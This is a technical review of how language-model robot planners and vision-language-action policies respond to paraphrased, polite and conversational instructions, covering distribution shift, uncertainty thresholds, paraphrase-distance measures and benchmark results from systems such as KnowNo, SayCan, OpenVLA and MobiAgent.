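# Reworded and conversational instructions to language-model robot planners: distribution shift and uncertainty estimation

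## How a language-model planner turns an instruction into robot actions

A language-model planner lets a person direct a robot in ordinary words. It uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. Software passes the LLM the person's instruction and a description of the scene, and the LLM's output becomes a sequence of steps for the robot. Developers usually build and test such planners on short commands in a uniform style, but people in a kitchen also say please, give reasons and mention things unrelated to the task.

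In *Foundation Models in Robotics*, Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) date the first attempts at this arrangement to 2018–2021. In those systems, ready-made language and vision models translated requests and recognised objects, but a hand-engineered controller still determined what the robot did. Models that output movements directly followed from about 2022. Both designs are still in use, often in the same robot.

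### One instruction on its way through a planner

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot in front of a counter with two bowls, one metal and one plastic. Someone asks it to place the bowl in the microwave. The request does not say which bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The paper's system, KnowNo, is convenient to follow because its prompts are public.

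The language model in KnowNo receives a text description of the scene instead of camera images. An object detector, or in some experiments a ready-made list, supplies the names of the objects, and software puts them into a sentence of the form "On the counter, there is...". This sentence becomes part of a prompt that also describes the model's role as a robot in an office kitchen, describes the drawers and bins, and includes a few worked examples from other scenes, each with a list of possible next steps. The person's instruction comes last. The worked examples guide the form of the model's answer without changing the model itself.

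The model responds to this prompt with four candidate steps that differ in meaning, including "put plastic bowl in microwave" and "put metal bowl in microwave". Software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. The model then receives a second prompt to give the letter of the correct option. The probability the model assigns to each option matters more than the letter it gives.

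Those probabilities need a word of explanation. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole sentence y with tokens σ₁ to σₖ is the product

p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁),

where every factor also depends on the prompt. Such a product shrinks as the sentence grows. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a five-token step would score 0.59 and a ten-token step 0.35, though the longer step need not be the worse plan. Sentences with the same meaning also get different scores: Ren and colleagues give the example of putting a sponge in a drawer "by first opening it" as against opening the drawer and then putting the sponge in. A single letter avoids the length problem, since all five answers are one token long.

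When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences in a simulated tabletop task where the options varied most in length, an average of 4.06 of the five options remained as candidates, compared with 2.17 when they scored letters. Where the options had similar lengths, the gap was small, at 1.33 compared with 1.18. Correcting the sentence scores for length did not help, so length cannot be the full explanation. The researchers suspect that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's probabilities more accurate.

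If one option stands out clearly enough, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person. A low-level controller turns the chosen step into movement. In the tabletop experiments, the controller was a simple pick-and-place routine that used the objects' positions. In the kitchen, it was mostly a learned policy, but for some of the harder tasks, including the microwave task, the team assumed known object positions and ran a scripted movement. When the movement was scripted, the wording of the request could affect only which option was chosen, not how the arm moved.

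Every probability in the chain depends on the entire prompt, so an extra sentence in the instruction can shift all five numbers and could change which option wins, even if the scene and the sensible action stay the same.

### Planners that score skills or write code

An earlier design kept the model from writing steps at all. SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built at Google, gives the language model a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The team proposed 551 such skills. For each one the model computes how probable the description is as the next step after the person's request. A separate network, which learned by trial and error in simulation, estimates how likely the skill is to work from the robot's present position. SayCan multiplies the two:

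score of a skill = p(description | request) × p(success | present state).

The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, software appends the skill's description to the text, and the process repeats until "done" scores highest. When asked for help with a spill, the robot finds a sponge, picks it up and brings it over. Without the second factor, the language model might propose using a vacuum cleaner that the kitchen does not have.

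In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74%. It planned correctly for 93% of the requests in terse, structured language and 87% in the loose style of crowd-sourced requests. Each group had only 15 requests, so the difference is one request.

In a side experiment, Ahn and colleagues removed the planner and fed the person's instruction directly to the network that performed the skills. Success fell to 0%. Many of the instructions needed several skills in a row, which would explain much of the failure, but the network also failed on all 15 that called for a single skill in natural wording, such as "Let go of the coke can". When software first replaced each instruction with the most similar command from the known list, 60% of the single-skill requests succeeded. With the planner, all 15 did. So the planner helped partly by translating the way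 people talk into the phrases that the skills had been built around.

Other planners write program code, which an interpreter runs on the robot. *Code as Policies* is the best-known example. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) counts it and SayCan as forerunners of the layered systems described below.

### Policies that go from words to motion

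A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements without writing a plan. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Physical Intelligence builds one. The developers start with a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with about four billion parameters. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing a finished model's training on narrower data, in this case recordings of robots at work. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes the model permanently.

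Each recording pairs images and joint positions with the movements that followed and with a text. The text is usually a short instruction from a human annotator, such as "clean up the kitchen", and the company's earlier models received only a short description of this kind as text. Training raises the probability of the recorded movements given the images and the text. This objective does not directly reward the policy for making the same movements when the same task is worded differently. The policy may well retain some of the original language model's knowledge that "put" and "place" mean nearly the same thing, but how much survives fine-tuning has to be measured.

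A task's canonical instruction is its fixed wording in the training data or in a benchmark. A small fine-tuning set can contain very few of these instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, a VLA policy that runs on the robot's own hardware, adapts to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples. With one instruction per example, fewer than 200 wordings cover everything the robot learns at that stage. π0.7, by contrast, trains on more detailed and more varied text, along with images of the desired result and notes on how well each recording went.

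### Layered systems, where wording matters twice

Many current robots combine the two designs. A planner receives the person's request and writes a short command, and a VLA policy carries it out. Many humanoid robots work this way, according to the trade publication SiliconANGLE. The model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a planner from July 2026, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output. The company's newest VLA policy, announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), dates from November.

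*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes how a robot handles a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then writes commands that don't mention London, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA policy breaks each command into shorter steps, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and can go down to steps as small as "move the gripper to the left" before it outputs motion.

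Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, put the structure into a formula. Write I for the person's instruction, l for the planner's command, o for the observations and a for the robot's action. Leaving out the memory of earlier observations, the system as a whole behaves as

p(a | o, I) = ∫ p(a | o, l) · p(l | o, I) dl.

The action depends on I only through l, so a good planner can protect the policy from a rambling request by turning it into a plain command. The prompt that Hu and colleagues use encourages this by requiring a single command, addressed to the robot, that takes no more than ten seconds to carry out. On simulated tasks with indirect instructions, such as putting "the item that monkey can eat" into the bowl, the policy alone succeeded in 51% of trials, and adding a simple planner raised this to 66%. The same planner made no difference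 on short, direct commands.

Wording can also cause problems in the step from l to a. The planner generates the words here, and nothing guarantees that they match the commands in the policy's training data. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the mismatch follows from the design, because the policy learns from the instructions in a dataset but in use receives sentences from a separately trained planner. *τ0-VLA* (2026) also uses the planner's generated subtask as the policy's language command at every step.

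Fine-tuning a policy can make it perform worse under a planner. Hu and colleagues took a small policy that completed 41% of long tasks under a planner and fine-tuned it on demonstrations from the same simulator in which they tested it. Its score fell to 7.5%, and they think the likely reason is that the policy had become worse at following slight rephrasings of the same instruction. In a second experiment, with other models and another benchmark, they fine-tuned a policy on a single instruction, and success under the planner fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. Both experiments changed the policy's training but not how the planner wrote commands. They are therefore evidence that policies can become less responsive to language in general, but they do not isolate the effect of a paraphrase.

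Failure counts from the Gemini Robotics Team give a rough idea of where layered systems go wrong. With a general-purpose model as planner, wrong plans or wrong commands to the policy caused failures in 25.5% of cases, and the policy itself failed in 13%. With a planner Google had adapted to robotics, both figures were 9%. The counts do not distinguish bad plans from good plans that were unsuitably worded.

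### Four ways to ask for the plastic bowl

Back to the counter with the two bowls. Suppose the person wants the plastic one heated, and consider four ways of asking:

- (a) "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave."
- (b) "Could you please place the plastic bowl in the microwave?"
- (c) "My back is sore from gardening all weekend, so would you mind putting the plastic bowl in the microwave for me?"
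- (d) "Put the bowl in the microwave. The metal one threw sparks last time."

Wording (a) is the canonical instruction. Wording (b) paraphrases it, using different words for the same outcome in the same scene. Wording (c) is a conversational request that surrounds the instruction with polite phrasing and the person's reason for asking. Neither addition changes what the robot should do.

Wording (d) is different because its extra sentence adds information that the bare command "Put the bowl in the microwave" lacks. The bare command fits both bowls. Common sense favours the plastic one, but the person may mean the metal one, either because they haven't noticed that it is metal or because they want it out of the way in a microwave that nobody is going to switch on. This is task ambiguity, uncertainty about what the person wants that would remain even for a perfect reader of the instruction.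 The remark about sparks removes nearly all of it, although it looks like incidental background, much like the gardening in (c).

These wordings raise two questions. The first is whether the longer wording is outside the model's distribution, meaning unlike the inputs developers used to train it or to tune its threshold for acting. The answer may differ between a general language model, which was trained on a great deal of polite and long-winded text, and a policy trained on a few hundred short commands. The second is how the system's uncertainty estimate should respond. If the estimate rises with every unfamiliar sentence, the robot will ask needless questions about (c), but if the estimate ignores background talk, the robot will gain nothing from (d) and remain as unsure about the two bowls as before.

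## When a reworded instruction is outside the distribution

Whether the remark about gardening is "out of distribution" for a planner depends on the body of data it is compared with, so the term has no meaning until someone names that reference. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for programs that detect unfamiliar inputs, therefore starts its definition with a reference distribution and counts an input as outside it if the input has almost no probability under that distribution. Earlier papers on the subject, including the seminal ones, did not give this definition.

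Even with a named reference, calling an instruction "out of distribution" doesn't specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a robot may meet a new starting position, a new kind of observation, different physics or a different reward. Rewording is a narrower case, in which only the words differ. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), detection research mainly looks for inputs with a new meaning, which a model should reject. A robot would be wrong to reject wording (c) on those grounds.

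### Three reference distributions

The widest reference is the text on which a general language model was pretrained. It contains so much polite and long-winded writing that all four bowl wordings are probably ordinary there, but this is hard to confirm because companies seldom publish the text. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new kinds of data, uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it. Assuming instead that a wording lies inside the pretraining data has the same weakness.

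Fine-tuning data can be far narrower. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, using OpenVLA, a VLA policy with seven billion parameters, and LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. Each published LIBERO version of OpenVLA learned from exactly ten canonical instructions, one per task, and the standard test repeats them character for character. If a microwave policy learned from wording (a) alone, then (b), (c), (d) and even (a) with a comma added would all have a probability of zero in its fine-tuning data. Read strictly, the definition therefore treats trivial and drastic changes alike, so a measure of distance is needed to grade them.

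Paraphrasing an instruction can sharply raise the policy's training loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated movement. On the same images, Li and colleagues recorded a loss of 0.0002 with the training string and 2.68 with a paraphrase. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 99.98% and about 7% for the demonstrated movement. The figures come from the first step of a training run, so they cover only a handful of examples. OpenVLA is built on Llama 2, a general language model for which the paraphrase was surely ordinary English. The same network can therefore process a sentence as ordinary language and still give a low probability to the movement that goes with it.

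A planner such as KnowNo has no robot fine-tuning, but it does have two small reference sets. These are the worked examples in its prompt and the calibration set, the labelled examples that developers use to set the threshold for whether the robot acts or asks for help. Ren and colleagues sampled 400 scenarios for each of their calibration sets. The sentences for the simulated tabletop followed a template of "put", "place" or "move", then a number or colour, then blocks or bowls, then a position relative to another object. The team replaced some terms with vaguer ones, such as "a few" or "receptacle", but the template had no slot for a reason or for "please".

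The instructions in the kitchen set were more loosely worded, and included "Place the bowl on the stove, please" and "Can you dispose of the bottle drink? It should have expired." The table compares the four bowl wordings with these references only by style and does not account for the tabletop having no microwave.

| Wording | General pretraining text | Fine-tuning on (a) alone | Tabletop calibration set | Kitchen calibration set |
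|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) plain command | ordinary | identical | ordinary | ordinary |
| (b) polite question | ordinary | unseen | foreign | ordinary |
| (c) sore back from gardening | ordinary | unseen | foreign | unlike the printed examples |
| (d) metal bowl threw sparks | ordinary | unseen | foreign | close to the expired drink |

Wording (c) is therefore within the language model's training distribution but outside the distributions of the fine-tuned policy's training data and the calibration set. A fine-tuned policy may make the wrong movement. A general planner may interpret (c) correctly but still apply a threshold that its developers set using other kinds of request. The threshold's statistical guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new cases together would not change their joint probability.

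### The same words, the same goals?

For a formal account, Ren and colleagues provide a convenient starting point. They define a scenario as an environment e, an instruction ℓ and a goal g, where the goal can be a set of end states that the person would accept. The joint probability of a scenario can be split into two factors:

p(e, g, ℓ) = p(e, g) × p(ℓ | e, g).

The second factor describes how people put their goals into words. Rewording changes this factor but not the first. The planner has to infer the goal from the scene and the words, so the relevant distribution is p(g | e, ℓ).

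*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* draws the usual distinction between covariate shift and concept shift, where x is the input and y is the correct output. Under covariate shift, only p(x) changes. Under concept shift, which the review calls label shift, only p(y | x) changes. For a robot, x is the scene and the instruction, and y is the goal. Rewording is a covariate shift if the same string in the same scene still implies the same goal, and a concept shift if new users mean something else by the same string.

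An invented example shows the first kind. Suppose everyone at the counter wants the plastic bowl heated. During calibration, 95 out of 100 people use wording (a) and 5 use wording (c). In a chattier household, 40 use (a) and 60 use (c). Both wordings imply the plastic bowl in both places, so this is a pure covariate shift. If the planner chooses correctly for 96% of (a) requests and 80% of (c) requests, its expected success is

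calibration: 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 95.2%

new household: 0.40 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 86.4%.

Success drops by almost nine points, although the planner is the same and neither sentence has changed its meaning.

Concept shift can occur with the bare command "Put the bowl in the microwave". During calibration, 90 out of 100 people who say it mean the plastic bowl. In the next household, which keeps its metal bowl in an unplugged microwave, 70 out of 100 mean the metal one. The accuracy of a planner that always picks plastic falls from 90% to 30%. A detector that reads only the instruction cannot detect the change, because the command's wording and frequency are unchanged.

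The two kinds of shift can also occur together, and a change in how people speak is enough to cause this. Suppose 80 out of 100 people want the plastic bowl and 20 want the metal one, and half of each group say just "the bowl". The bare command then means plastic in 40 out of 50 cases, or 80%. Now suppose the people who want plastic start to speak more carefully, and only 8 of them still use the bare command, while the other group doesn't change. The bare command now means plastic in 8 out of 18 cases, or 44%, even though everyone wants the same bowl as before. So it isn't safe to assume that a change in wording alone is a covariate shift, at least where some of the wordings are ambiguous.

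More context can fix this. In the review's example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If the input also names the product, the conflict disappears, leaving at most a covariate shift. The sentence about sparks in wording (d) resolves the ambiguity of "the bowl" in the same way.

### Why length and word overlap mislead

For policies trained on robot data, the number of extra or altered words in a request does not show how far it is from the training distribution. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested single-edit changes on π0.5, an earlier policy from Physical Intelligence. The policy turned on a stove every time for "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time for "switch on the hot plate". In another of their tests, changing one letter, from "Pepsi" to "pepsi", raised success by 44 points.

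Conversational padding can do less damage than rearranging a sentence, even though it adds many more words. When Li and colleagues reworded ten LIBERO tasks in a conversational register, with polite frames and filler openers, OpenVLA's success fell by 28 points. Structural rewrites, which rearranged the sentence, lowered it by 48 points. A paraphrase's relative length correlated only weakly with the drop in success in all three policies that the team examined (−0.13, −0.13 and −0.20).

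Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, explain why ordinary overlap scores suit robot commands badly. A command such as "turn on the stove" depends on a verb and an object. A score like BLEU, which translation researchers use to count shared word sequences, gives "the" as much weight as "stove". The team's own measure splits the distance in two:

distance = 1 − (½ × keyword similarity + ½ × structural similarity).

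Keyword similarity is the average of how closely each content word in the original matches its nearest equivalent in the paraphrase. Structural similarity is based on the number of edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, relative to the size of both trees. Because keyword similarity is calculated only over the original's words, the gardening remark in (c) would hardly affect it, and nearly all of the added distance would come from structural differences.

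This distance improves on word overlap, but it does not reliably predict failure. Requests like "Could you turn on the stove?", which keep the object's name, have an average distance of 0.12. Commands that only swap the object for a synonym, such as "Turn on the cooktop", have distances of 0.11 or 0.12. Yet Kim and colleagues found that changing the object's name was a stronger cause of failure than making the action indirect. Their explanation is that a stove allows few actions, so the policy can still make a good guess when the verb is odd, whereas there are many objects and the training data often gives each a single name. A general language model has been trained on many mentions of hot plates and cooktops, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern in an LLM planner.

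### Perplexity and embedding distance

Two common measures try to capture unfamiliarity more directly. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For an instruction with k tokens σ₁ to σₖ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/k) × Σ log p(σᵢ | σ₁, …, σᵢ₋₁) ).

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a sentence so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows.

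Perplexity measures how unusual an instruction is relative to the scoring model's training data. Perplexity under a general language model cannot show that "hot plate" was missing from a policy's training data, because the phrase is fluent English. Embedding distance is measured from reference sentences that someone chooses, so it is better suited to comparing an instruction with a list of fine-tuning commands or a calibration set.

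Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so fluent talk can hide a strange word. Suppose a seven-token command has six tokens with a probability of 0.5 and one odd word with a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is 4.9, compared with 2 if the odd word were as predictable as the rest. Adding 21 tokens of fluent small talk at 0.5 each lowers the perplexity to 2.5, which makes the request look more normal even though it still contains the odd word.

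Embedding distance is an inconsistent predictor of how much a paraphrase lowers a policy's performance. Across 210 paraphrases, Li and colleagues found that those closer to the training string lowered OpenVLA's performance less, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The correlation was 0.21 for OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of the policy, and −0.02 for π0.5. Each paraphrase had only about eight trials, and the resulting noise weakens any correlation. But the averages by paraphrase type don't follow embedding distance either. Conversational paraphrases were the furthest from the training strings, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, yet they lowered performance less than structural rewrites, at 0.86. The similarity averages cover all forty tasks, while the performance averages cover only ten. Li and colleagues did not include instruction perplexity in this comparison, so whether it is a better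 predictor than embedding distance on robots is an open question.

Neither measure establishes that two instructions mean the same thing. In the same study, a candidate that replaced "place" with "drop" had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the original, although dropping a bowl is a different task from putting it down. Detectors that use a policy's internal features, such as random network distillation, also measure how familiar an input is relative to the policy's own training inputs, not whether it means the same thing as another instruction.

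### Checking that a paraphrase is a paraphrase

A reworded instruction that never occurs in the reference data has no observed goals, so a person or a program has to judge whether it implies the same goals as the canonical instruction.

Li and colleagues generated and filtered their paraphrases automatically. One language model wrote them, and a second rejected any that would not require a competent robot to do exactly the same thing in every situation. A loose threshold on cosine similarity removed a few more. One of the researchers then labelled the 240 paraphrases used in the experiments, without seeing which type or task group each belonged to, and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. That is a lot for paraphrases that had already passed a strict filter. But only one person labelled them, and that person knew the hypotheses and recorded no reasons, so it is hard to tell how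 much of the disagreement comes from the program missing changes and how much from the researcher judging too strictly.

Rewording still lowered average performance substantially when only the approved paraphrases were counted. OpenVLA's performance drop went from 38.0 to 35.7 points on the original ten tasks, and from 36.8 to 31.8 on LIBERO-Goal, a group of tasks that the robot can identify only from the instruction. The rejected paraphrases on LIBERO-Goal produced a drop of 55.8 points, which is consistent with the policy sometimes following the altered instruction and the benchmark marking it as a failure. Including such paraphrases exaggerates the effect of rewording, by about five points on LIBERO-Goal. Results for individual phrases are much less reliable, because each is based on a few trials and the phrase might be among the rejected third.

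Equivalence also depends on the scene. "The bowl" is a fair paraphrase of "the plastic bowl" only if there is just one bowl on the counter. In the notation above, two strings are paraphrases in scene e if p(g | e, ℓ) is the same for both, and a judge given only the two sentences cannot check that. Watts and Cui found 23 sets of near-identical phrases with significantly different success rates on π0.5, but removed 8 because a general word such as "bottle" or "stand" could refer to more than one object in view. They removed a set only if the ambiguous phrase did worse, which is reasonable because ambiguity could lower the success rate but is unlikely to raise it.

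Their remaining sets also need some caution because they tested 426 pairs of phrases without correcting for the number of tests. They estimate that about 21 pairs would look significant by chance. On tasks from the policy's fine-tuning data, 44% of pairs showed a significant difference, far more than chance would produce. On other tasks the share was 5%, about the chance rate.

Researchers also disagree on which rewordings preserve meaning. LIBERO-Para counts "Carefully turn on the stove" as a paraphrase of "Turn on the stove", while Li and colleagues used a filter instructed to reject any added constraint on how gently to act. LIBERO-Para also includes "Is the stove heating up?" as an indirect request. A person might well mean it that way, but a robot could also reasonably take it as a question and answer "no" after checking the stove. When a policy fails on such an item, the cause may be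 task ambiguity rather than unfamiliar wording.

Automatic scoring is unlikely to be dependable for heavily reworded instructions, where a reliable check matters most in robot tests. *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (2022) reports that, on a set of paraphrased tweets unrelated to robots, automatic scores agreed less with human judgements as the wording differed more, with a marked drop in the most heavily reworded quarter.

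Wrongly labeling a reworded instruction "meaning-preserving" is a worse problem for tests of uncertainty than for tests of success. If the rewording has made the instruction ambiguous, the robot should become less certain and ask for clarification, but the test will count its question as a false alarm. Tests of uncertainty therefore need labels from several people who have seen the scene.

Wordings from real users would also help, because paraphrases written by a language model may not resemble the way people talk to robots. Watts and Cui showed acquaintances videos of successful tasks and asked how they would request each one from an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. They received 37 submissions and kept 392 phrases, with typing errors left in. The respondents never saw the canonical instructions, so they chose their own words based on what they noticed in the videos, which may not exactly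 match the simulator's criteria for success.

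## How planners built on general language models handle paraphrases and conversation

Rewording should affect a planner built on a general language model less than it affects a fine-tuned policy, because the planner's training was not limited to ten instruction strings. Tests with paraphrases of similar length mostly support this, but they are small, and the most recent one compares the structure of the plans instead of their success. The effect of conversational requests is harder to judge because they usually add several things to a command at once.

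### Three phrasings of the same chore

*MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a layered system for robots that drive around a home and handle objects. In a side test, the team took four chores from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities, and worded each in three ways. They gave every wording to their own planner and to the planner of a rival system, RoboClaw, then counted the steps in each plan. Both planners ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and started from the same camera image.

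| Chore | RoboClaw, steps under each phrasing | Spread | MobiAgent, steps under each phrasing | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the radio | 3, 2, 3 | 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |
| Bin three soda cans | 6, 12, 3 | 9 | 12, 12, 12 | 0 |
| Stack two storage boxes | 4, 2, 2 | 2 | 10, 9, 10 | 1 |
| Fetch two beers | 5, 4, 4 | 1 | 7, 7, 10 | 3 |
| Average spread | | 3.25 | | 1.0 |

The spread is the length of the longest plan minus the length of the shortest. It averaged 3.25 steps for RoboClaw and 1.0 for MobiAgent, but the whole difference comes from the chore involving soda cans. Without that chore, both planners average 1.33.

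RoboClaw's three plans for the cans differ in step count but describe the same work. Under one phrasing, each can gets a single step that covers finding it, carrying it and dropping it in the bin. Under another, each can gets two steps, and under the third it gets four. A robot that could carry out all the steps would put the same three cans in the same bin under any of the plans, so a change in step count doesn't mean the task failed.

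MobiAgent's plans are steadier here because its planner is more constrained. It must label each step with a skill from a short catalogue (move to, pick up, place, open, close and a few more), and its prompt allows only one such action per step. The catalogue therefore determines how finely the planner divides the job, however the instruction is worded. RoboClaw's planner writes free-form sentences, and nothing fixes how much of the job each one covers. Some are more than thirty words long. Liu and colleagues expect such sentences to be far outside the distribution of a policy trained on short commands, though they did not test them on one.

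The catalogue restricts the verbs in the planner's commands but not the object names. When the person said "kitchen bin", MobiAgent's plan included "pick up kitchen bin from floor", while the example commands used to train its policies contain "trash can". Liu and colleagues describe the resulting commands as strictly in-distribution. That is fair for the verbs, but the planner passes new object names to the policy unchanged, and these are among the changes that policies handle worst.

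Comparing step counts can also miss a real problem. One phrasing of the storage chore began "Carry both storage boxes from the living room into the garage", and MobiAgent's plan for it was only one step shorter than its plans for the other two phrasings. In that plan, the robot picks up both boxes before putting either down. Liu and colleagues report in their analysis of failures that a single container is too large for one gripper and needs both arms, so the plan is impossible if followed literally.

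The two seven-step beer plans raise a similar doubt because they mention picking up only one bottle, though the person asked for two. This may be harmless, since a single step covered both bottles in the training data. The ten-step plan makes a separate trip for each bottle, which Liu and colleagues call redundant, but it leaves out the walk back to the refrigerator.

MobiAgent plans again after every step, using new camera images, so it may correct such mistakes. Success rates for each phrasing would show whether it does, but the team reports success only for the benchmark's own instructions, at 65% over ten trials of each chore. The team also gives only one plan per phrasing. Because a language model can produce different plans from the same words, one plan per phrasing is not enough to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation.

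### Earlier tests of plain paraphrases

Two older studies reached reassuring conclusions, but with models that are now well out of date. In the first, *ChatGPT Empowered Long-Step Robot Control in Various Environments* (2023), Wake, Kanehira and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write plans for VirtualHome, a simulated house. They found that it performed the same when instructions were reworded, for example from "Take the book from the table" to "Grab the book from the table", but the paper gives no figures for this comparison.

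The wording of the developers' own text had a more visible effect. VirtualHome has one action called "Put" for placing something on a surface and another called "PutIn" for placing it in a container with a door, and GPT-3.5 often confused them. It did so less often when Wake and colleagues renamed them "PutSurface" and "PutContainerWithDoor", even though the person's request stayed the same.

The second study, *Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024), also concerns the developers' text. It presents LLMFP, a system in which the language model translates the problem into variables and constraints and writes these as program code. A solver, which is a conventional program, then searches for the shortest sequence of actions that satisfies all the constraints. One test problem was Blocksworld, in which a robot arm restacks blocks. Its input consists of a description of what the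 arm can do and a request that gives the starting positions and the goal.

Hao and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the description of the arm but not the request. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLMFP produced correct plans for 46 of 50 problems (92%), compared with 93% of 602 problems under the original description. Fifty problems are too few to rule out a moderate loss, since a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 81% to 97%. A developer normally writes the description once, so the result is better evidence of how carefully that text has to be worded than of how people may phrase their requests.

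The same study includes a harsher test, Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and one block "craves" another instead of resting on it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the plans itself, its rate of shortest-possible plans fell from 43.2% to 0.5%. The rate for OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, fell from 88.4% to 31.9%. With the solver, Claude's rate rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. The solver needs only consistent names, whereas a model that plans directly relies on what the words usually mean. This reliance mostly helps with real paraphrases, because "cooktop" and "stove" have similar associations in ordinary text.

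### Human-like requests taken together

*InteLiPlan* (Ly, Lu and Havoutis, 2024) tested planners for a household robot that fetches objects, using commands closer to everyday speech. It used four standard request commands and 23 more that it describes as variants found in human-like conversation. The table gives the percentage of correct plans for two small language models that received instructions only through a prompt. The last two rows cover cases where something went wrong, such as the camera failing to find an object, and the model had to make a new plan from the person's advice. The study used nine standard ways of giving that advice and 18 new ones.

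| Situation | Mistral 7B, standard | Mistral 7B, new wording | DeepSeek 8B, standard | DeepSeek 8B, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known object, no failure | 100 | 86.3 | 100 | 98.9 |
| New object, no failure | 90 | 78.9 | 90 | 95.8 |
| Known object, recovery from a failure | 52 | 49 | 100 | 54 |
| New object, recovery from a failure | 29 | 36 | 35 | 39 |

In the simplest case, the same change of wording lowered Mistral's score by nearly 14 points and DeepSeek's by one. The size of the drop therefore depends on the model as well as the wording, and it can differ greatly between two models of similar size. The percentages in the columns for new wording without a failure are consistent with a test of 95 requests, in which Mistral would have produced 13 wrong plans and DeepSeek one.

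DeepSeek's score fell from 100% to 54% with new wording, and it fell further, to 35%, when the wording stayed standard and only the object changed. The prompted model seems to have managed recovery only when everything was familiar.

After fine-tuning on 300 written examples, both models planned correctly for every newly worded request with a known object and no failure. Both are small enough to run on the robot's own computer, and a larger model accessed over the internet may lose less accuracy on reworded requests before fine-tuning. Ly and colleagues report a single score for all 23 variants, so their results don't separate the effects of politeness, indirectness and extra talk.

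### Politeness

Taken literally, "Could you please place the plastic bowl in the microwave?" is a question about ability. A planner that has to choose a skill or a lettered option cannot reply "Yes, I could", so its output format offers some protection against a literal reading. The risk of such a reading is greater when software first classifies what the person says.

*Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) describes a household interface in which a language model decides whether an utterance is a directive or something else, such as a question or a greeting. Only directives become robot actions, and everything else gets a spoken-style reply in text. A polite request is phrased as a question but meant as a directive. A capable model would probably classify it correctly, but if it did not, the robot would reply instead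 of acting. The team left evaluating the replies to greetings and questions for later work.

Hao and colleagues found an actual case of this confusion with LLMFP, in staff scheduling rather than robotics. One type of request asked whether a worker named Gu could "transition from Sun14 to Sun7". The benchmark intended this as an order to move the shift, but the system sometimes treated the move as optional and returned whichever schedule was cheaper. The sentence is awkward, and people would hesitate over it too, but the system made the same error that "could you" can cause, treating an instruction as a question about what is possible.

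Otherwise, the evidence on politeness is indirect. SayCan's groups of terse and crowd-sourced requests were too small to reveal anything but a very large drop caused by "please" alone. Tests on VLA policies do not isolate politeness either. For example, one paraphrase Li and colleagues used ends in "could you do that", but it also moves the plate to the front of the sentence and describes the bowl as "wedged".

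Large paraphrase tests outside robotics don't necessarily show how models handle conversational instructions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a procedure that generated five rewordings for nearly all of 53,966 questions from question-answering benchmarks. The model that wrote them had to preserve each question's meaning and keep it in question form. Those rules are sensible for measuring knowledge, but they prevent the test from comparing a command with a polite question.

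### Unrelated background

Small talk unrelated to the task can raise the probability that the model assigns to a step that fits the small talk. The software around the model may also respond to the extra words, and that effect is easier to trace.

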